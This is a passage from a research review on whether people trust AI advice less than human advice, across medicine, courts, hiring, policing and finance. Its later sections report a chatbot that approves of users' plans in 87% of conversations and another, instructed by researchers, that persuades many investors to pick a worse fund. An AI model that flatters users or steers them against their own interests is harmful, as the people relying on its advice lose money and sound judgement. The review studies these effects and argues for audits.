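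Participants gave answers labeled as human an average trust rating of 4.04, compared with 3.82 for answers labeled as AI. Yet they trusted the answers GPT-4 had actually written slightly more than those written by professionals (3.97 to 3.89). AI answers with a human label had the highest average, 4.07, and human answers with an AI label had the lowest, 3.76. Participants apparently liked the AI's answers but disliked being told that an AI had written them.

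Some participants trusted professionals more because professionals are accountable. One said they have "moral and professional obligations about not giving misinformation". Others doubted the quality of the online material an AI learns from. The trust questionnaire asked whether the information appeared objective, so the AI's lower trust score already included how objective participants found it.

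The questions ranged from general topics such as weight control to symptoms and treatments, but the type of question made no significant difference to trust or to the effect of the label. However, participants read about burn treatment without having burns themselves. About nine in ten were under 35, and older patients may react differently.

### Courts

In the divorce experiments, people trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one, especially when the case was emotionally complex. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) found no such preference when the judge and the AI only gave advice (*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*). They based their two experiments on Japan's lay judge system, in which citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together.

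Participants read about a murder and chose between prison and a suspended sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). An experienced judge and an AI trained on case law had received the same information but disagreed. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed. If people listened more to the judge than to the AI, their sentences should have been harsher when the judge recommended prison.

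The researchers expected this to happen when there were strong reasons for mercy. In the first experiment, one version of the case involved a woman who had killed a violent husband, and in the second, one involved a man whose terminally ill mother had wanted to die. These circumstances made participants much more lenient, lowering the average sentence from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. But whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference, with or without the mitigating circumstances.

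People may have given the two recommendations equal weight, or they may have ignored both. Conflicting recommendations can cancel each other out, leaving jurors to decide on the facts. No group received a single recommendation, so the results don't show which explanation is correct. The researchers also excluded about half of the participants for failing questions about the case, which left 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second.

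The jurors also had less reason to worry about the AI than the spouses in the divorce experiments. The jurors were deciding a stranger's case and kept the final say, while the spouses imagined submitting their own case to a machine that would decide it alone. The two sets of results could therefore differ because of who was at risk or who was in control, as well as because of the type of case.

Other experiments suggest that people can prefer a human judge even when little is at stake, so high stakes can't be the only reason. Watamura and colleagues describe research by Chen and others in which people rated a human judge's procedure as fairer than a robot's in consumer disputes, where the stakes are usually low, as well as in bail decisions and criminal sentencing.

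### Hiring

Job applicants react worst to a rejection when it comes from an AI and gives no reason. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, a recruiter or an AI chatbot interviewed them, asked questions that felt too personal, and turned them down. Half of the rejection letters gave no reason. The others said the leading candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field and had held senior positions in the industry.

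Participants rated the rejection from 1 to 5:

| Rating | AI, no reason | AI, with reason | Recruiter, no reason | Recruiter, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Respectful treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Giving a reason reduced the recruiter's lead over the AI in outcome fairness from 0.32 to 0.05. Ratings of respectful treatment also rose more for the AI than for the recruiter. The recruiter's lead in process fairness fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but this change was not statistically significant. The experiment measured fairness rather than trust, and even the best ratings were well below the midpoint of 3.

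Applicants may assume that a recruiter had a sensible reason even if the letter doesn't give one, much as people think they understand a judge's reasoning until they try to explain it. The letter cited years of experience, which are easy to count. Citing a quality such as leadership might have helped the AI less, but the researchers tested only one explanation, so their results don't show whether it would.

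The findings on unexplained rejections seem to contradict Choi and Chao, whose participants rated an AI as fairer than a manager after a loss. But in Choi and Chao's first experiment, the manager had to choose between two interns, which made favouritism easy to suspect, whereas the Austrian applicants had no obvious reason to think the recruiter favoured anyone.

Some of them may still have expected prejudice. Among people rejected by the AI, those who had experienced more discrimination rated the outcome as fairer, while there was no clear link among people rejected by a recruiter. This is weak evidence that impartiality appeals most to people who expect prejudice. By contrast, past discrimination was linked to ratings of respectful treatment only among people rejected by the recruiter.

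### Policing and government

In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) found no sign that the 642 people they studied in the UK insisted on human judgment in decisions to stop and search someone, even though these affect a person's liberty. In one scenario, a police sergeant noticed some men behaving suspiciously and searched them. In the other, an inspector sent more officers to a high-crime area, leaving fewer for other places. The sergeant and inspector relied either on their own knowledge and experience or on an algorithm.

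People trusted the search about equally whether or not it relied on the algorithm, but they trusted the inspector's decision much less when it did, by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern. The algorithm scored slightly higher than the officer's own judgment for the search and lower for the patrols, so the overall difference was not significant.

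Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about racial bias in stop and search and may therefore welcome a machine's involvement. This would resemble the finding that people prefer an AI to a human they know to be biased. The explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they expected the sergeant to be prejudiced. People may also have thought that an inspector knew things about the neighbourhood that the algorithm didn't.

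The result about searches also doesn't fit the worry that an AI overlooks what is unique about a person, although the participants were not imagining being searched themselves. The officer made the decision in every version, so the experiment measured trust in an officer who relied on an algorithm, not in an algorithm acting alone.

Half of the participants read that the decision had worked, either because the search turned up items that could be used in a crime or because crime in the area fell. Success raised trust by about the same amount whether or not the officer had used an algorithm. People therefore didn't judge failure more harshly when an algorithm was involved, unlike participants in the original experiments on algorithm aversion. But a single failed search is weaker evidence of a bad algorithm than a series of wrong forecasts.

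People have mixed views on governments using AI in general. Magistro analysed answers from 17,000 people in 16 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. A narrow majority, 55.6%, supported most of the reasons they were given for using algorithms and AI in government. But someone can support a reason such as saving money and still not want an algorithm to decide their own benefit claim.

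### Risk, moral content and custom

Comparing domains can't show on its own that risk makes people avoid AI, because risky tasks also differ from safe ones in other ways. Filiz and colleagues had German students choose between an algorithm and human experts for services ranging from matchmaking to reading MRI scans. The researchers had considered that people might think harder about grave decisions and so choose the algorithm, which was the better option, more often. Instead, students chose it less often for the graver services. But those services also involved doctors and lawyers, whom people may trust more than they trust matchmakers.

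A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the stakes. Roberts did this in a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, with 384 people making investment decisions. Participants gave more weight to advice from a human than from an AI, but the stakes did not affect the weight they gave the AI's advice. The health information study found the same preference for the human label across general and treatment questions. Neither study put participants at serious risk, so the results may not hold when an error could kill someone. But they suggest that risk has a smaller effect than the differences between domains imply.

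The moral content of a decision could explain why people want so little AI in court judgments and hiring, even after allowing for risk. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) propose a broader explanation: people fear AI in an occupation when they think the job needs qualities that AI lacks. They asked 10,000 people, 500 from each of 20 countries, about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. The mismatch between the qualities people wanted and those they thought AI had was associated with how much they feared it.

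On this account, people can react differently to two equally risky decisions. They may want a judge to be merciful but a radiologist mainly to be right. The link is a correlation, however, and people who already fear AI may be less willing to credit it with good qualities.

Familiarity may also matter, since people could be comfortable with AI weather forecasts simply because computers have made them for decades. The policing experiment gives some support to this, as people who had just read about an officer using an algorithm were slightly more in favour of the police using such technology than people who had read about an officer's own judgment. The difference came mainly from those who read that the algorithm had worked, which suggests that familiarity helps when the experience is good.

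Fear of AI also varies by country, which suggests that it depends on more than the task. According to a press release about the 20-country study from the German science news service idw, people in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States were more afraid of AI, especially as doctors and judges, than people in Turkey, Japan and China. The risk of the task can't easily explain this, because a wrong diagnosis is dangerous everywhere. But countries differ in how good their doctors and courts are and in how used people are to AI.

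Custom is especially hard to separate from risk because institutions often introduce AI first where mistakes matter least, so the uses people are familiar with tend to be the safer ones. An experiment could separate the two by describing one type of court case and varying both the penalty, from a small fine to years in prison, and how long the court had used its AI. If people objected to a new AI that could impose only a small fine, but accepted one that had sentenced people to prison for twenty years, custom would matter more than risk.

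## Stated trust compared with actual reliance

A saver may say in a survey that they would never take investment advice from an AI, then ask a chatbot where to put a bonus and do what it suggests. Economists call the survey answer a stated preference and the investment a revealed preference, because the investment shows what the saver chose when money depended on it. The two often differ for reasons unrelated to AI. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) mentions doctors who may not prescribe the treatment they say they prefer, and house buyers who want a large plot but buy a small one.

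Much of the evidence for a trust gap consists of stated preferences, such as ratings of an imagined judge, which may not match how people behave. But using an AI doesn't prove that someone trusts it, either. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey in which 54% of 836 British retail investors had used AI to find investment information. Some may have done so because a human adviser costs too much. To learn whether the source of advice affects behaviour, researchers have to randomly assign each person a human or AI adviser and measure how much the advice changes their decisions.

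### Following the adviser they didn't want

*Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes three experiments of this kind by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes. More than 1,250 people made investments that could win or lose them real money. They first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount.

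In all three experiments, human and AI advice moved people's investments about equally. In one experiment that also looked at trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular recommendation. For instance, someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs can still think its advice about a fund is right.

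Kappes sees a similar pattern outside the laboratory. People in Britain and the United States are increasingly worried about AI, yet a growing number use it for study, work and in their private lives. Younger people view AI more negatively than older people do but use it more.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments with the same design, which may be the first two of the three. The 138 participants in one and 578 in the other each made 26 or 32 investments. They rated their preference for an adviser from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), and the average was 56.78, only slightly on the human side. The average weight they gave to advice was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advice.

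A preference this slight can lead a clear majority to choose a human adviser while having little effect on how much people rely on the advice. Suppose everyone in a group would give a human's advice a weight of 0.44 and an AI's a weight of 0.42. If they had to pick one adviser, they might all pick the human, which would look like a strong aversion to AI. But the human's and the AI's advice would influence people's judgements almost equally if a researcher assigned the advisers at random.

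Musso (2024), in an abstract with the same title, reports that people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser made better use of its advice. People's intention to take advice from a source was also a better predictor of their behaviour than their preference between the two sources. Asking survey respondents "Would you follow this AI's advice?" may therefore predict their behaviour better than asking "Would you rather have a human?"

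In other investment experiments, the source did affect how much people relied on advice, but not always in the same direction. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, who were more likely to follow recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Yet most people chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. By contrast, the German savings bank's customers followed advice more when a banker had worked on it with the AI. Roberts also found that people gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but only when it recommended investing less.

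These results show that researchers can't use people's stated preference between advisers to predict how much they will rely on an AI, though the source of advice may still matter in some cases. People's choices can also differ from their later opinions, as when people chose an algorithm to divide their earnings but liked its decisions slightly less than a human's.

### A live conversation about a donation

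In the investment experiments, people preferred human advisers but followed both kinds of advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that found the opposite preference, again with little sign of an effect on behaviour. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

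Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference. They also found it more rational and more convincing. But those who had talked with the chatbot donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked with a person and £30.40 for those who had talked with nobody. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

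The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that talking with the chatbot instead of a person could have lowered the average donation by up to about £8 or raised it by up to about £3.

Donations were probably similar partly because both kinds of adviser recommended similar amounts. When they suggested a figure, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. In conversation, the model adapted to what the participant wanted, but when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

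The chatbot also approved of the participant's plans, openly or implicitly, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and it never challenged them outright. An adviser that mostly approves of what people already intend to do has little chance to change their plans, however much they trust it. Agreement may even increase trust, since participants who felt that their adviser had agreed with them also found that adviser less manipulative, whether it was the chatbot or a person, though this is only a correlation.

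### How a conversation differs from a label

In a live conversation, unlike in a vignette, replacing a human adviser with a chatbot also changes how the adviser behaves. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 from the human advisers. It also shared more facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations more often. The ratings therefore reflect how good each conversation was as well as what people think of AI.

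The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people rate identical advice lower because it comes from an AI, but a better guide to what happens when people chat with an AI about a real decision. They can explain their circumstances, ask questions and judge the answers, so they have less need to rely on their general beliefs about AI than a loan applicant who sees only an AI's signature on a refusal letter.

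The human advisers were other participants, who may have known no more about malaria charities than the people they advised. People trusted the chatbot much more than these advisers, but the difference might have been smaller or absent if the adviser had been a charity expert. The researchers truthfully told everyone whether they would talk to a human or an AI, but only 64% of those paired with a human believed it. Trust in the chatbot was still higher when Maier and colleagues looked only at the people who did.

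Experiments with one-way advice, where people read a recommendation but can't reply, have had mixed results. Maier and colleagues describe one in which advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it. Whether the source affects behaviour therefore depends on more than conversation.

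### Ratings and bets by language models

Language models can also rate one source as more trustworthy but choose the other. Bo and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024. They first asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as flying a plane and recommending music. All eight rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models also gave the algorithm higher ratings when it was called an "expert algorithm".

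The researchers then adapted the original experiments on algorithm aversion. For six tasks, they showed each model ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always picked the better one would have bet on the algorithm 50% of the time.

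The models bet on the algorithm too often. They chose it in about 70% of trials when predicting students' performance or whether someone would reoffend. The imbalance was smallest for diagnosing heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the rest. Five of the eight models were significantly better in every task at identifying the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. People did the reverse in the original experiments, where seeing a statistical model's forecasts made them less willing to bet on it.

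These models are now old, and their bets mean little because they couldn't spend the winnings. The ratings and bets also rested on different information, because the models received a record of performance only before betting. Even so, if a patient had asked one of these models whether to trust a cardiologist or an algorithm, it would probably have favoured the cardiologist. The same model might have chosen the algorithm if a hospital had let it assign the diagnosis, even when the algorithm was worse.

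The experiment is also a reason not to read too much into people's answers. Rating two advisers and betting on one are different tasks, so someone can rate one adviser higher and bet on the other without secretly disliking either.

### When lower trust is a mistake

Whether distrust of an AI is a mistake depends on how good its advice is. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not otherwise. Ignoring better advice is underreliance, and following worse advice is overreliance. People who give human and AI advice the same weight can still make either mistake. Musso and Kappes did not test how good the AI's recommendations were, so their results can't show whether people relied on them appropriately.

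To rely on advice appropriately, people need some idea of how good their own judgement is. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation with another player, each participant predicted how much money that player had given them and rated their own confidence. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, and could change their prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's own.

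Among participants who had a good sense of when they were right, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence had less effect on whether people took the advice among those whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Participants were also less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Advice may therefore lower people's confidence even when they don't follow it, and a measure of weight on advice would not capture this. But every participant received advice, so some of the drop may have come from being asked twice.

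### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

To tell whether people rely on advice appropriately, researchers need a decision with a correct answer. Most investments don't have one in advance, because the riskier option may or may not pay off. Greubel and colleagues solved this problem by having participants choose between two funds that tracked the same fictional stock index but charged different fees. One fund took a smaller commission from each payment, and the other took a smaller management fee from the final balance. For any regular payment:

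final balance = (payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

The index multiplies both balances by the same amount, so one fund is better whatever the market does. Suppose fund A charges a €1 commission and a 10% management fee, while fund B charges €4 and 5%. Leaving out the growth of the index, a payment of €20 gives:

A: (20 − 1) × 0.90 = 17.10

B: (20 − 4) × 0.95 = 15.20

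With a payment of €100, fund B is better:

A: (100 − 1) × 0.90 = 89.10

B: (100 − 4) × 0.95 = 91.20

The two funds are equal at €58. Someone paying in less should choose A, and someone paying in more should choose B.

In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), about 3,700 people chose between funds and earned more if they chose well. Without advice, about 64% chose the better fund. That share rose to about 87% with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote the better fund, and fell to about 34% when they instructed it to promote the worse one.

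These figures roughly measure both kinds of mistake. Good advice prevented nearly two-thirds of the wrong choices that people would otherwise have made, while bad advice turned nearly half of the right choices into wrong ones. If each version of the chatbot had advised half of the participants, the group would have done slightly worse overall than with no advice.

A chatbot with a disclosed conflict of interest influenced participants about as much as the neutral one. The researchers presented it to some participants as their bank's chatbot, and these participants learned that the bank could profit from their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Greubel and colleagues cite similar research on shopping, in which telling people that a product was sponsored did not significantly reduce a chatbot's ability to sell it.

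Human advisers had less influence than the bank's chatbot, although they earned a commission when investors chose the fund they promoted. The chatbot led 9.9 percentage points more people to the better fund than the advisers did, and 13.6 points more to the worse one. Most of the advisers were ordinary participants. The gap narrowed but remained in a smaller test with people who worked as financial advisers.

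The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments and sent a similar number of messages, though the chatbot's messages tended to be longer. Greubel and colleagues suspect that the chatbot argued better. Their evidence is tentative because the persuasiveness scores came from GPT-5 mini, which also powered the chatbot and may have rated its own style more highly.

More than 87% of people who invested larger amounts chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did so after misleading AI advice. This group also knew more about finance on average. Only about 28% of those who invested smaller amounts chose correctly on their own, which is worse than chance. Good AI advice raised this to more than 74%.

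Financial knowledge may not fully explain this difference. The fund with the lower management fee is better for large investments but worse for small ones. Most people in both groups seem to have picked it, which happened to be right for the larger investors. Some of those investors may have chosen correctly by luck, and so been easier for a chatbot to talk out of a choice they couldn't have defended.

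### Loan officers who overrule an algorithm

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which professionals used a highly accurate algorithm to evaluate loan applications. They could disagree with its recommendations, but only some could see the main factors behind each one.

Evaluators who saw these factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. They could notice when its output seemed inconsistent, for example if the factors it highlighted did not fit together. Overruling it in such cases improved decisions, but disagreeing too often made them worse.

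A loan officer who overrules an algorithm on a fixed number of loans can lower or raise accuracy, depending on which loans the officer picks. Suppose the algorithm is right about 90 of 100 loans, and the officer reverses 10 of its decisions. If the officer picks those 10 at random, about 9 will have been right and 1 wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 82. Now suppose the officer picks 10 loans on which the algorithm's reasons conflict, and it was wrong about 6 of them. The officer corrects 6 mistakes and makes 4 new ones, so the total rises to 92.

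Lu says the improvement came mainly from approving qualified borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected, without a significant rise in risky approvals. Such an applicant benefits more from an officer who is willing to question the AI than from one who trusts it completely or is constantly suspicious of it.

The evaluators saw only a few important factors for each loan. This may be why they did better than the people in earlier experiments who missed a model's large mistakes when they could see all its workings.

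### Why neither objectivity nor distrust is a reliable guide

People can't tell from how objective an AI seems whether a particular piece of its advice is better than their own judgement. A chatbot could sound calm and factual whichever of the two funds it promotes. Greubel and colleagues did not measure how objective people thought the chatbot was, but judging it by its manner would not protect people from bad advice if both versions seemed equally objective.

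General distrust doesn't help people tell good advice from bad either. If it halved the chatbot's influence in the fund experiment, the share of people choosing correctly would rise from 34% to about 49% with bad advice, but fall from 87% to about 76% with good advice.

Which effect matters more depends on how often the advice is good. The published estimates put the gain from good advice at 23.6 percentage points and the loss from bad advice at 29.3. If *q* is the share of conversations in which the chatbot promotes the better fund, the chatbot does more good than harm when:

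23.6 × *q* > 29.3 × (1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above about 55%, where distrusting the chatbot would leave people worse off on average. Below that, they would choose better without it. Customers rarely know *q* for their own bank's AI, and they can't infer it from how they feel about AI in general. The bank or an outside auditor could measure it. Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers behind the fund experiment, argues that providers should have to use monitoring and audits to make sure their AI's advice serves customers' interests.
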